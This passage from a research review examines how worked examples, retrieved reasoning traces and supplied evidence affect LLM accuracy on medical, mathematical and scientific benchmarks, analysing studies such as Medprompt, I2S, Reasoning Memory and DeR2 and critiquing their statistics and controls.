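Eleven physicians also reviewed 75 answers from Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had trained on the traces. The physicians checked for overlooked details in the question, errors of medical knowledge and errors of logic. The main weakness was limited medical knowledge. In one case, a patient had a rash on the palms and soles, inflamed joints, red eyes and erosions on the penis after a risky sexual contact. The model eliminated options methodically, but it ruled out the correct diagnosis, Reiter's syndrome, on the false premise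 that the syndrome does not typically cause such skin lesions, and chose syphilis instead.

The paper doesn't give the number of errors of each kind, and only one physician reviewed each answer. The model had already learned from trillions of words of general text and thousands of worked medical solutions, so it is not surprising that gaps in knowledge stood out more than faulty logic. A model without that training might fail differently.

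### A small model that did better without examples

*Small Model Syndrome*, an anonymous manuscript submitted to ICLR 2026, tests Medprompt's components on MedQA with Llama-3.1-8B. It includes a test of the model reasoning without any examples, which Medprompt's published breakdown and the experiment by Ferrazzi and colleagues both lack.

| Examples in the prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
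| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.39% | 64.03% |
| Five random examples | 41.66% | 60.73% |
| Five similar examples | Not tested | 61.30% |
| One similar example | Not tested | 57.22% |

Of these prompts, the one with an instruction to reason and no examples gave the best result. Adding random examples lowered accuracy by 5.7 points when they contained only answers, and by 3.3 points when they included rationales and the model could reason. A one-sentence instruction to reason could give the model almost all of the 19-point gain that appears to come from rationales when only prompts with five examples are compared.

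Choosing the five worked examples by similarity added just 0.6 points. The manuscript describes the evaluation set as MedQA's 1,273 test questions but also gives the number of questions as more than 14,000. If the first figure is correct, the gain is about seven questions, which could easily be due to chance.

Ferrazzi and colleagues found a larger effect with the same model. On the English version of MedQA, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.1% with two random worked examples and 70.9% with two similar ones. The rationales may explain why the effect was larger. In their study, a larger model wrote the rationales with access to Wikipedia and the correct answers, so a similar example could supply facts that Llama lacked. *Small Model Syndrome* does not specify who wrote its rationales. The two studies also used different prompts and numbers of examples, so this explanation is a guess.

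Examples also fail to help in some cases beyond small models and medicine. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that recent strong models, such as the Qwen2.5 series, did no better at mathematics with traditional worked examples than with an instruction to reason. The examples mainly made the output follow the expected format.

### Similar questions without answers

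A similar question can help even if the prompt does not contain its answer. Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering*, searched a database of 38 million questions for the five most similar to each test question. They included these in the prompt to Mixtral-8x7B without answers or rationales. On 500 factual questions, accuracy as judged by human annotators rose from 73.5% to 79.3%.

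Most of the retrieved questions were different wordings of the test question, so they added few facts. Lauriola and colleagues suggest that a second wording helps the model understand the request and recall what it already knows. For example, a model asked whether it is dangerous to eat expired yogurt might give a better answer if the prompt also contains "How long after the expiration date is yogurt safe?", because the related question could lead it to recall a more specific fact.

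Mixtral achieved much of the gain without a search. Its accuracy reached 78.0% when it wrote its own alternative questions first and then answered in a separate step. In a larger test on 2,000 questions, Lauriola and colleagues found that similar questions worked better than Wikipedia paragraphs, and that adding the answers to those questions worked better still. The added answers may supply missing facts or, in some cases, the final answer.

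The method did not help every model on every dataset. With five equivalent questions chosen by people, Llama2-70B improved from 77.7% to 84.4% on one dataset, while Smaug-72B fell from 83.6% to 72.3%. Smaug-72B improved by 4.5 points on another dataset. These are older models, and the study did not include reasoning models, which might recall the same facts by thinking for longer.

The result means that similar examples without rationales are not a neutral baseline in experiments on demonstrations. Their questions alone may improve recall, which could explain part of the 3 points that Ferrazzi and colleagues' models gained from similarity when the examples had no reasoning traces. Recall may not explain the whole gain, because those examples also contained answers.

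### Examples from other domains

Taking the examples from a different kind of task can also reduce the influence of shared facts. *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used five logic benchmarks and the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, retrieving examples from one benchmark to help with questions from another. Prompts with and without examples both asked for brief reasoning, so the comparison avoids the problem of a baseline that forbids reasoning.

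The largest gains were on LogicalDeduction, a set of multiple-choice deduction puzzles. Gemma3-27B improved from 77.7% to 90.0% when embedding search supplied examples from ProofWriter, a set of deductive proofs. On GSM8K, where the same model already scored about 93%, no source of examples changed the result by more than half a percentage point.

Smaller models often did worse with examples. On LogicalDeduction, Gemma3-4B lost between 19 and 20 points when a keyword search chose examples from any of three other logic benchmarks. When an embedding search chose examples from the same benchmarks, the change ranged from a loss of 2.3 points to a gain of 2.0. Adding more examples tended to help models with 12 billion parameters or more, but had an unstable effect on models with 3 to 7 billion. Liu and colleagues describe this as a threshold above which a model can absorb examples from another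 domain.

Liu and colleagues argue that the examples repair the structure of the model's reasoning. In one case, Gemma3-27B left out a step in a chain of deductions without an example, but included it after seeing a problem with a compatible structure. To look for a wider pattern, they had another model classify the structure of questions that Gemma3-27B got right only with examples. They didn't do the same for questions it still got wrong with examples, so it is unclear whether a matching structure made success more likely.

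Some of the study's results suggest a more general effect. With embedding search, GSM8K examples raised Gemma3-27B's accuracy on LogicalDeduction by 8.3 points, the same gain as examples from the logic benchmark FOLIO. Yet GSM8K's arithmetic word problems seem to have much less in common with deduction puzzles than FOLIO's problems do. Perhaps any worked problem encourages more careful steps or makes the task's format clearer. A test with randomly chosen examples could help settle this, but the study compares retrieved examples only with a prompt that has none.

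### Logic or format

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) found that models shown demonstrations with invalid reasoning kept 80–90% of the performance they had with valid demonstrations on arithmetic and multi-step factual questions. The models still wrote coherent reasoning for the new questions. If models learned a method from the rationales, invalid rationales should have been much less useful than valid ones.

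In the problem from Wei and colleagues, a man has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. An invalid rationale, invented here for illustration, could be "Three minus two is one. Five times two is ten. Ten plus one is 11." The arithmetic and the answer are correct, but the steps have nothing to do with adding the new balls to the old ones.

Rationales still worked much better when they referred to the question and put their steps in a sensible order. The models had presumably learned to solve such problems in training, and the demonstration mostly showed them what kind of answer to write. Invalid steps could be much more harmful for a task that a model has not already learned.

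Sprague and colleagues found something similar when they compared direct answers with chain of thought, both with and without examples in the prompt. Chain of thought helped on largely the same datasets either way, and by similar amounts. The one exception was a task about assigning people to teams, where chain of thought helped only when the prompt contained examples. The researchers suspect that the examples clarified the final step, which the instructions had left unclear.

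Given these findings, a useful rationale could still teach a method or supply a fact, but accuracy alone is a poor way to tell whether it did. An experiment could test whether rationales teach a method by comparing valid and invalid ones for the same examples, while keeping the facts and final answers the same.

### Demonstrations and reasoning models

A reasoning model already writes out its own steps, so worked solutions in the prompt help it less. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama et al., 2024) tested Medprompt's components on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Without any examples, o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA, compared with 90.2% for GPT-4 with all of Medprompt. Adding five examples lowered o1-preview's accuracy. On other medical benchmarks, examples generally made no difference or lowered accuracy, while ensembling improved it on every one.

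The researchers suggest that the extra examples may have confused the model. The examples also had little room to help, since o1-preview had only about 50 wrong MedQA answers left to correct, and the answer key may be wrong for some of those questions. Prompting the model to think for longer did improve its results, so it could still benefit from more reasoning of its own.

The examples may have been worse than the reasoning o1-preview would have produced by itself. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tried to rule this out by using long traces from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, as the examples. For each question in AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, they retrieved the most similar solved problems from a collection of 114,000. They tested five smaller reasoning models, including two that were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

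Every model did worse with examples on both benchmarks, and the losses grew with the number of examples. On AIME, accuracy fell by roughly 6–16% with one example and by up to 35% with three. On GPQA-Diamond, it fell by 1–5% with one and 4–8% with three. The traces were good and their style was familiar to some of the models, so poor quality and unfamiliar style can't easily explain the whole decline. But the experiment did not test random examples, so it is unclear whether similarity caused the harm or any long trace would have done the same.

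Wang and colleagues propose two causes. The first is that a model treats a similar problem as the same problem and copies its steps. In their illustration, the example problem is to find two four-digit numbers, made from the digits 1 to 8, with the smallest possible difference. Its solution splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The test question is about eight-digit numbers, made from the same digits, that are divisible by 22. The model's solution required the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to each add up to 18, which the researchers call a misapplied shortcut.

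That conclusion is correct. The digits 1 to 8 add up to 36. A number is divisible by 11 only if the two sums, $O$ and $E$, differ by a multiple of 11. Since $O+E=36$ is even, $O-E$ is also even, so the sums must be equal or differ by at least 22. A difference of 22 or more would make one sum at most 7, which is impossible because the four smallest digits add up to 10. Hence $O=E=18$. The number must also be even to be divisible by 22, and the model may have missed that or reached the right step for a bad reason. Still, this case is weak evidence that copying misled the model.

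The second proposed cause is that the model fails to transfer a useful method from an example. One example handles a rule against certain neighbors by listing every forbidden pair. The test question is about people choosing from a row of 16 chairs so that nobody has a neighbor on both sides, which means two people may sit together but three in a row may not. Listing the neighboring chairs would have made this easier to see, but the model didn't, and it treated the rule as a ban on any two people sitting together. A model could make the same mistake without an example, so this case alone does not show that the example caused it.

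When the researchers let a model reason with the example and then removed it before the model answered, accuracy was higher than with the example present throughout, but lower than with no example. This suggests that much of the harm happens while the model is writing its reasoning trace.

Their remedy, Insight-to-Solve (I2S), therefore keeps the worked solution out of the reasoning as well. The model first lists the similarities and differences between the two questions. It then reads the example's solution, notes which techniques should carry over, and solves the test question using only those notes. A longer version, I2S+, adds up to three rounds in which the model critiques and revises its reasoning trace.

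Both versions make extra calls to the model, so the fairest comparison is with a system that uses extra calls differently. Wang and colleagues include one that answers the question several times without examples and takes the most common answer. The table shows percent accuracy on AIME 2025.

| Model | One answer | Vote of 3 | I2S | Vote of 32 | I2S+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
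| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |

On AIME, I2S scores 4 to 6 points higher than a single answer, but only 1.3 to 2.7 points higher than a vote among three answers, which uses a similar number of calls. With 30 problems and five runs, the lead over the vote is two to four correct answers out of 150. On GPQA-Diamond, that lead is at most 0.2 points. I2S+ does slightly worse than a vote among 32 answers on AIME, but better for two of the three models on GPQA-Diamond. Its scores on both benchmarks are also biased upward, because the main results use the number of revision rounds that scored best for each model.

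I2S avoids the losses that came from putting the same kind of example directly into the prompt, but most of its gain over a single answer may come from the extra computation. Running the same procedure with an unrelated example would show how much the similar example's content contributes.

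## Retrieving past reasoning instead of documents

A RAG system can search stored reasoning traces the same way it searches documents. It still selects items by similarity, but each trace shows a method for solving a problem. For example, an article on probability might give a formula for coin tosses, while a trace from a coin problem shows how a model turned the problem into an equation, solved it and checked the result.

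In the experiments on demonstrations, similar traces helped models with medical questions but made reasoning models worse at competition mathematics. Arabzadeh and colleagues nevertheless argue that traces are a good collection to search when solving problems in mathematics, science and code. They attribute RAG's poor results on such problems to the choice of collection, because documents mostly supply facts and the model needs to know how to work through the problem.

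### From a trace to a hint

Their system works as follows:

1. Gemini-2-thinking, an older Google model, solves about 59,000 problems, roughly 90% of them mathematical. The researchers keep its traces.
2. A filter removes items that overlap with the test questions, about 1.8% of the total.
3. A program splits each trace into chunks of 512 tokens. In other versions, it keeps the trace whole, or a small model rewrites it.
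4. For each new question, an embedding search returns the three closest items.
5. The solver receives these items and the question, with an instruction to use any helpful hints and strategies.

The filter measures overlap by Jaccard similarity. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of 13-token sequences in two texts, then

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

and the cutoff is 0.05. This measure suits texts of similar length. Counting words instead of tokens for simplicity, a 60-word question has 48 such sequences, and an average whole trace of 1,641 words has 1,629. A trace that quoted the entire question would score only 48/1,629, or about 0.03, and pass. The filter is stricter if it compares the question with the stored problem alone. For AIME, the dates offer better protection, because the source problems are older than the 2025 and 2026 examinations.

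One stored problem illustrates the effect of rewriting a reasoning trace. Someone flips $n$ coins, and the probability of at most one tail is 3/16. The task is to find $n$. Of the $2^n$ possible outcomes, $n+1$ have at most one tail, so $(n+1)/2^n=3/16$ and $n=5$. The original trace takes 3,867 tokens to reach this answer.

| Format | Contents | Version for the coin problem | Tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
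| Structured | Up to seven steps | Write the equation, rearrange it, test whole numbers, show that only one works | 391 |
| Semantic | Three increasingly brief summaries | The last one: turn the condition into an equation and search the whole numbers | 526 |
| Reflection | Likely mistakes and useful checks | Do not assume that only one solution exists; test the answer in the original equation | 630 |

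Rewriting the whole collection in all three formats cost $64.74.

### Traces compared with documents

The researchers tested three solvers on AIME 2025–2026, GPQA-Diamond and 202 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. These are some of the AIME accuracies, in percent.

| Text added to the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.7 | 78.3 | 53.3 |
| Random documents | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
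| Mathematical web pages | 85.0 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| Wikipedia, first copy | 88.3 | 71.7 | 56.7 |
| Wikipedia, second copy | 90.0 | 76.7 | 41.7 |
| Program code from GitHub | 91.7 | 76.7 | 60.0 |
| Live web search | 83.3 | 75.0 | 60.0 |
| Whole traces | 86.7 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| Split traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |

Split traces raised Gemini's accuracy by 26.7 points, while no document collection raised it by more than 6.7. Random documents did not change accuracy, so extra text alone does not explain the gain. But the experiment did not test traces from unrelated problems, so the results cannot show that the search found useful methods.

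Whole traces did not help GPT-5 and lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy by 5 points. This partly matches the losses Wang, Liang and colleagues found when they used long traces as demonstrations.

On GPQA-Diamond, split traces added only 1 point for GPT-5 and GPT-OSS and 2 for Gemini. On LiveCodeBench, the gains ranged from 1 to 3.5 points. The gains may be small partly because the collection contains little science and very little code. Documents again gave mixed results. GitHub code raised Gemini's GPQA score by 3.5 points, more than split traces did. Posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange lowered GPT-OSS's score from 70.7% to 34.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A fall that large may point to a technical fault, such as answers the scoring program could not read, although distracting passages could also do some harm.

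### Final outputs, other writers and rewritten traces

A retrieved trace also shows the solver a related problem and its answer, which could explain the gains. To test this, Arabzadeh and colleagues searched a collection of the same model's final outputs without the preceding reasoning.

| Benchmark and collection | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME, final outputs | 81.7 | 83.3 | 68.3 |
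| AIME, split traces | 91.7 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond, final outputs | 84.8 | 70.7 | 80.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond, split traces | 84.8 | 71.7 | 79.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, final outputs | 59.4 | 58.4 | 56.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, split traces | 60.9 | 58.9 | 48.0 |

Traces did better than final outputs on AIME for all three solvers, although the difference for GPT-OSS was a single question. Final outputs still raised Gemini's score by 15 points, more than half the gain from traces. On LiveCodeBench, final outputs beat traces by 8.4 points (17 problems) for Gemini. This difference is larger than any gain from traces on that benchmark, though the researchers call it slight.

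The control is also less strict than it sounds, because a reasoning model's final output usually includes a short worked solution. The comparison is therefore mostly between that solution and the longer reasoning that produced it. A collection of problems with only their final answers would better isolate the effect of the reasoning steps.

Scores depended heavily on which model wrote the traces. Arabzadeh and colleagues had QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B solve the same 59,000 problems. On AIME, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 80.0% with traces from Gemini-2-thinking, 68.3% with those from QwQ and 45.0% with those from GPT-OSS, which was worse than with no traces. GPT-OSS answered just one more question correctly with its own traces than without them. The paper doesn't compare the correctness of the three sets, so it is unclear whether errors, style or something else caused the differences.

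The results only partly support Arabzadeh and colleagues' conclusion that rewritten traces consistently outperform raw ones. Rewritten traces beat whole raw traces in 23 of 27 comparisons (three formats, three solvers and three benchmarks), but against split raw traces they did better in eight, equally well in three and worse in 16. The highest score for each solver often comes from a rewritten format, but picking the best of three formats after seeing the scores favors rewriting.

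Rewriting the traces seems more useful for smaller models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, structured traces raised the scores of four open models by 6.8 to 13.6 points, while split raw traces changed them by between −2.5 and +2.2 points. However, MATH dates from 2021, so its problems could have appeared in many collections before this one.

### Sixty questions

The two years of AIME have 60 questions, so each is worth about 1.7 points. GPT-5's 5-point gain from split traces equals three questions, GPT-OSS's gain equals four questions, and Gemini's equals 16.

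Arabzadeh and colleagues say they sampled eight answers to each AIME question and averaged the results. Each score would then average 480 answers, and most scores would not equal a whole number of questions out of 60. Yet every AIME score in the paper does, and every GPQA-Diamond score equals a whole number of questions out of 198, which would be very unlikely if the scores were averages. Perhaps each score counted only one answer per question, or the result of a vote among the eight.

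If so, the gains for GPT-5 and GPT-OSS could easily be due to chance. Even if the traces never turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the exact version of McNemar's test would give p = 0.25 for three extra questions and p = 0.125 for four. Gemini's gain is much more secure. It missed 12 questions with split traces, so at most 12 answers can have changed from right to wrong, and at most 28 from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic is then at least

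$$\frac{(28-12)^2}{28+12}=6.4$$

which is above the 3.84 needed for significance.

Scores on such small tests can vary widely between runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran nine models with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with scores varying most on sets of 30 and 40 questions. Averaging over eight answers makes scores steadier. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), such averages for two small models varied by at most 2.5 points across three seeds on AIME 2025 and 2026.

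Some other results from Arabzadeh and colleagues also look like noise. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on AIME both with split traces and with code from GitHub. Gemini's scores with the two copies of Wikipedia differ by 15 points. Changing the embedding model lowered Gemini's score with semantic traces from 83.3% to 75.0% but raised GPT-OSS's score with structured traces from 81.7% to 88.3%.

### The 16,000-token limit

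Gemini's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but a limit on output length could account for part of it. The solvers could generate at most 16,000 tokens per answer, and a model that runs out of tokens before it answers scores zero.

The paper shows this happening with an AIME 2026 problem about "cousins", which are sets of integers that have the same size, share no elements, and can be paired so that each pair differs by 1. The set {2, 4, 6} has four cousins: {1, 3, 5}, {1, 3, 7}, {1, 5, 7} and {3, 5, 7}. A run of $k$ numbers spaced two apart has $k+1$ cousins, and the counts for separate runs multiply. The task is to find the size of the smallest set with exactly 4,040 cousins. Since 4,040 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, the runs have 1, 1, 1, 4 and 100 elements, for a total of 107.

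Without retrieval, all eight of Gemini's attempts stopped mid-sentence before reaching an answer. With three reflection-style items in the prompt, seven of eight were correct. The excerpts of those items printed in the paper warn against unjustified assumptions about sets and recommend proof by contradiction, but they do not mention runs or multiplying counts. The items therefore seem unlikely to have supplied the method, though they may have helped Gemini reach a conclusion sooner.

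Let $f$ be the share of answers that a model finishes and $a$ its accuracy on those. Unfinished answers score zero, so

$$\text{accuracy}=f\,a$$

If Gemini finished two thirds of its answers without retrieval and got 80% of those right, it would score 53.3%. If traces let it finish every answer and $a$ stayed the same, it would score 80.0%. These match the reported scores, but the paper does not give the share of unfinished answers, so the values of $f$ and $a$ are invented.

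Gemini's unaided score looks low. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives 72.0% for the same model on AIME 2025, and a model with that score would have to get only about 35% on AIME 2026 to average 53.3% over both years. The two small models in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* scored about as well on the later exam as on the earlier one, with averages 2 points lower and 5.5 points higher. Their outputs on the two exams averaged between about 17,600 and 19,100 tokens, over the 16,000-token limit. Gemini's outputs may be shorter, though, and its low score could have a cause other than the limit, such as a setting that reduced its thinking.

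GPT-OSS shows less sign of a problem. Its unaided score of 78.3% is close to the 80.0% that OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports on AIME 2025 at medium reasoning effort. The model card reports 92.5% at high effort, so reasoning longer may help this model more than retrieved traces do, as long as the limit leaves room for it.

With the best rewritten traces, GPT-5's average cost fell from 1.22 to 1.04 cents per question despite longer prompts, so it must have written less. Gemini's average cost rose, which counts against the idea that traces simply shortened its answers, but that average covers all three benchmarks and includes the cost of the longer prompts.

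Under this limit, split traces raised Gemini's AIME score far more than documents did, but it is unclear whether Gemini solved problems that were previously beyond it or finished more of those it could already solve. Finishing sooner is still useful to someone who pays for each token, but a higher limit might produce the same accuracy without any collection. Rerunning each condition with a higher limit and counting the unfinished answers would help settle the question.

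### Retrieving a procedure during reasoning

A search based on the whole question may return a trace that doesn't help with the step where the model is stuck. Wu, Sachan and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning*, store smaller pieces. They built their system, Reasoning Memory, from DeepSeek-R1's traces for about 3.2 million problems. QwQ-32B divided each trace into general subquestions, about ten on average, and wrote a procedure of roughly 200 tokens for each, which produced 32 million subquestion-procedure pairs.

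When the solver starts to think, the system inserts an unfinished sentence that prompts it to search for a similar basic problem, and the solver completes the sentence with a query. A search then finds the closest stored subquestions, and the system inserts a matching procedure into the solver's trace. One AIME question asks for the sum of all bases $b>9$ in which 17 divides 97. The solver's query was about converting 17 from base $b$ to decimal, and the search returned a general procedure for converting between bases. The conversion gives $b+7$ and $9b+7$, but this is the routine part of the solution. The procedure doesn't include the harder step, which is to notice that $9b+7=9(b+7)-56$, so $b+7$ must divide 56.

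Reasoning Memory also samples several answers under different procedures and keeps the shorter ones, because long traces often indicate uncertainty. Wu and colleagues therefore include a baseline that samples the same number of answers and keeps the shorter ones without retrieval. The table gives average accuracy over six tests in mathematics, science and coding, calculated from their results with eight samples per question.

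| Model | No retrieval | Shorter answers only | Reasoning Memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 41.3% | 43.5% | 45.5% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 45.4% | 52.6% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.4% | 63.8% | 69.3% |
| Average | 50.0% | 53.3% | 58.0% |

Selection accounts for 3.3 points of the 8-point average gain, and the rest of the system accounts for 4.7. Another control, with 30 samples per question, kept the query but inserted no procedure. Compared with this control, the procedures raised OpenThinker's score on AIME 2024 by 21.1 points and the DeepSeek model's by 2.0. The solvers could write up to 32,768 tokens, about twice the limit in Arabzadeh and colleagues' experiment, so the benefit of stored reasoning does not seem to depend on a tight limit.

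The two studies got different results with simpler forms of retrieval. Wu and colleagues also tried adding the first 256 tokens of three similar traces, or a short summary of one. Average accuracy fell from 50.0% to 44.4% with the first method and 45.1% with the second. The summaries resemble the structured traces that helped in Arabzadeh and colleagues' experiment, but the studies used different solvers, trace writers and search models. Testing both collections with the same solvers would show which of these differences matters.

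Another experiment compares facts with procedures directly. For each problem in three benchmarks, GPT-5.2 wrote either a paragraph of background facts or a paragraph of general strategy. Both kinds of paragraph helped all six models on average. Strategies helped more, but only by 0.8 to 3.3 points. GPT-5.2 had read the problem, so either kind of paragraph could hint at the solution, even though GPT-5.2 was instructed to avoid this.

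Retrieval may also add less if a model has already learned from similar traces. Wu and colleagues tested a Llama model that Nvidia had probably trained on versions of the same source collection. On AIME 2024, the model scored 65.8% unaided, 69.2% with selection alone and 70.8% with Reasoning Memory. On GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench, Reasoning Memory did no better than selection alone.

### A better document collection

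Retrieving documents may also give poor results because the collection itself is poor. *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CompactDS, a collection of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, textbooks, academic papers, mathematical sites and other sources. With ten passages retrieved from it, Llama 3.1 8B's average score on five demanding benchmarks rose from 48.3% to 55.1%. With three passages from Wikipedia alone, the average was about 49%.

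Stronger models gained less. Llama 3.3 70B's average rose from 68.8% to 71.2%, but its scores fell in all three subjects of the full GPQA set. The reasoning model QwQ-32B improved from 58.1% to 63.1% on GPQA-Diamond (10 questions) and from 91.0% to 93.2% on 500 MATH problems (11 questions).

Later tests of CompactDS with reasoning models were less favorable. Arabzadeh and colleagues found that CompactDS added 1.6 to 5 points on AIME but did not improve any solver's GPQA-Diamond score. Wu and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 66.9% to 60.2% on GPQA-Diamond and from 58.6% to 38.8% on AIME 2025.

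Leaked test questions could explain some of the earlier gains. Lyu and colleagues removed a paragraph from CompactDS only if its Jaccard similarity to a test question exceeded 0.70, whereas Arabzadeh and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.05. When Lyu and colleagues applied a much stricter filter to web search results, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the MMLU Pro benchmark fell from 46.4% to 42.8%. They do not report how much of the improvement from CompactDS would remain under the same filter.

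Documents can also contain methods. When Lyu and colleagues searched only mathematical web pages and proofs, Llama 3.1 8B's score on MATH rose from 46.9% to 52.7%. Such pages can include worked solutions as well as definitions and theorems, so a gain from retrieving them does not show that the model lacked facts.

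## Questions that need both supplied evidence and reasoning

Suppose a courier charges $5 for the first 2 kilograms of a parcel and $1.50 for each further kilogram. Sending 7 kilograms then costs 5 + 5 × 1.50 = $12.50. A model can't work this out without having seen the prices, however long it reasons, and once it has them it still needs to do the calculation. It can fail at finding the evidence if the search doesn't return the price list, at extracting the information if it reads the wrong row, or at applying the information if it charges $1.50 for all 7 kilograms.

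Gold evidence rules out the first kind of failure because the experimenter puts the right text in the prompt. If the experimenter supplies only the pricing rule instead of the whole list, the model has nothing left to extract, and any remaining errors should come from applying the rule. Another approach is to keep the search step and swap the parts of the system. *Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) tests every pairing of three search models and two answering models on the same 100 criminal law questions to compare what each part contributes.

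### How DeR2 builds its questions

*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DeR2, a benchmark that supplies evidence both as documents and as a short list of what matters in them. The researchers work mainly at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's parent company, and M-A-P, a non-profit research community.

Doctoral students wrote the questions from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025. Each student worked only in their own field and earned 2,500 yuan per question. Every question comes with an answer, a worked solution and a list of the concepts, theorems and formulas that the solution needs. The students then searched the source paper's references for documents that contain these concepts, and added distractors, which are on the same subject but contain none of the concepts. No document may give away the answer. Each question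 has 6.5 documents on average.

Each question's writer screened it by giving it to a model without web access, such as DeepSeek-R1. The model had to fail all three attempts without the concepts. With the concepts, it had to succeed at least once and fail at least once in three attempts. A reviewer then repeated the tests.

Ying and colleagues gave the finished questions to 14 models with four different inputs.

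| Input | What the model has to do | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question only | Recall or work out the concepts, then apply them | 55.9% |
| Question and needed concepts | Apply the concepts | 75.4% |
| Question and relevant documents | Extract the concepts, then apply them | 62.9% |
| Question, relevant documents and distractors | Pick out the relevant documents, then do the same | 51.2% |

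All four prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning, so the benchmark varies only the evidence and cannot measure what reasoning adds.

### The gaps between the four scores

Relevant documents helped all 14 models, by an average of 7.0 points. The list of concepts helped more, by 19.5 points. The 12.5-point gap is roughly how much the models lose by having to extract the concepts from full papers.

Adding distractors then lowered the average score by 11.7 points, more than the relevant documents had raised it. This left 12 of the 14 models below their question-only scores, although all the relevant documents were still available. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, scored 64.2% with the question alone, 68.3% with relevant documents and 53.7% once distractors were added. The exceptions were GPT-5.2, which rose from 65.8% with the question alone to 71.1% with all the documents, and Gemini-3-Flash, which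 rose from 60.5% to 66.0%. Distractors lowered GPT-5.2's score by only 0.3 points, compared with 9.9 for its predecessor, GPT-5.1, so newer models may be much less vulnerable to them.

Ying and colleagues suggest that documents can lead a model to abandon a workable approach of its own and then fail to build a sound one from the text. The scores fit this explanation, but they also fit a simpler one, in which the model takes the wrong method from a distractor.

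The models still lost about a quarter of the available marks when the prompt contained every concept they needed. Neither search nor extraction can explain these losses, so the most likely cause is trouble applying the concepts. In one case, DeepSeek-V3.1 had to say how many equations a geometry method produces for three given arrangements of the numbers 1 to 4. The supplied concepts described how the method builds its equations, but the model made up a shortcut. It counted the places where the next number is smaller (two in 2143, for example), added up the counts and answered 4 instead of 7.

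The models' written reasoning also suggests trouble with extraction. For five of the models, another model checked what share of the needed concepts appeared in the reasoning. The share was about 28% both with the question alone and with relevant documents, with or without distractors, but 69% with the list of concepts. So the documents seem to have added hardly any of the listed concepts, even though they raised scores. The contrast may be exaggerated, however, because a model that has the list can repeat its wording, which makes a match easier to recognize.

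### Screening, scoring and shortened documents

An average of 55.9% is surprisingly high for questions that a model had to fail three times. Luck may explain part of this. A model that solves a question 30% of the time will fail three attempts in a row about 34% of the time (0.7³). The reviewer's repeat test lowers this to about 12% (0.7⁶), but the writers could also revise a question and try again. Newer models may also know more than the ones used for screening, and some may have seen the source papers in training.

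The scoring is another possible cause. The paper describes its scores as accuracy, but the grading prompt allows scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for each answer. A model could therefore average 50% without getting any answer fully right. The grader also gives credit for clear reasoning that uses the necessary concepts, which could favor the condition that lists them.

The screening also affects the score with concepts, because it removed questions that the test model could always answer once it had them. The concepts were therefore bound to be hard to apply to the remaining questions. Models lost 24.6 points in this condition, which shows that they can fail to apply concepts they are given, but not how often they fail on ordinary questions.

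Shortened documents may account for some of the extraction gap. Ying and colleagues cut any text longer than 30,000 characters to its first and last 15,000. A 60,000-character paper would lose its middle half, where derivations often appear. In one failed case, Gemini-3-Pro wrote that the derivation it needed was missing from the text, and it reconstructed a formula from a later section instead. In this apparent extraction failure, the evidence may have been missing from the supplied text.

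The prompts also differ in other ways. The model was instructed to open files one at a time through a tool, cite them, and not guess when it had documents, but not when it had only the question or the concepts. The instruction not to guess could have reduced the benefit of relevant documents, but it can't explain the effect of distractors, since both document conditions used the same prompt.

Besides sparing the model a search, the list of concepts gives it only what a specialist considered important, stated briefly. Sometimes the list also supplies details missing from the question. In Gemini-3-Pro's failed case, the question asks for a black hole solution in a theory of gravity with an "external coupled matter field", but doesn't identify the field. The list of concepts specifies an electromagnetic field and gives its equations. Gemini answered with a solution for empty space, which lacks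 the term for electric charge. The 19.5-point gain from concepts therefore reflects added knowledge, expert selection and, at least in this case, a clearer question.

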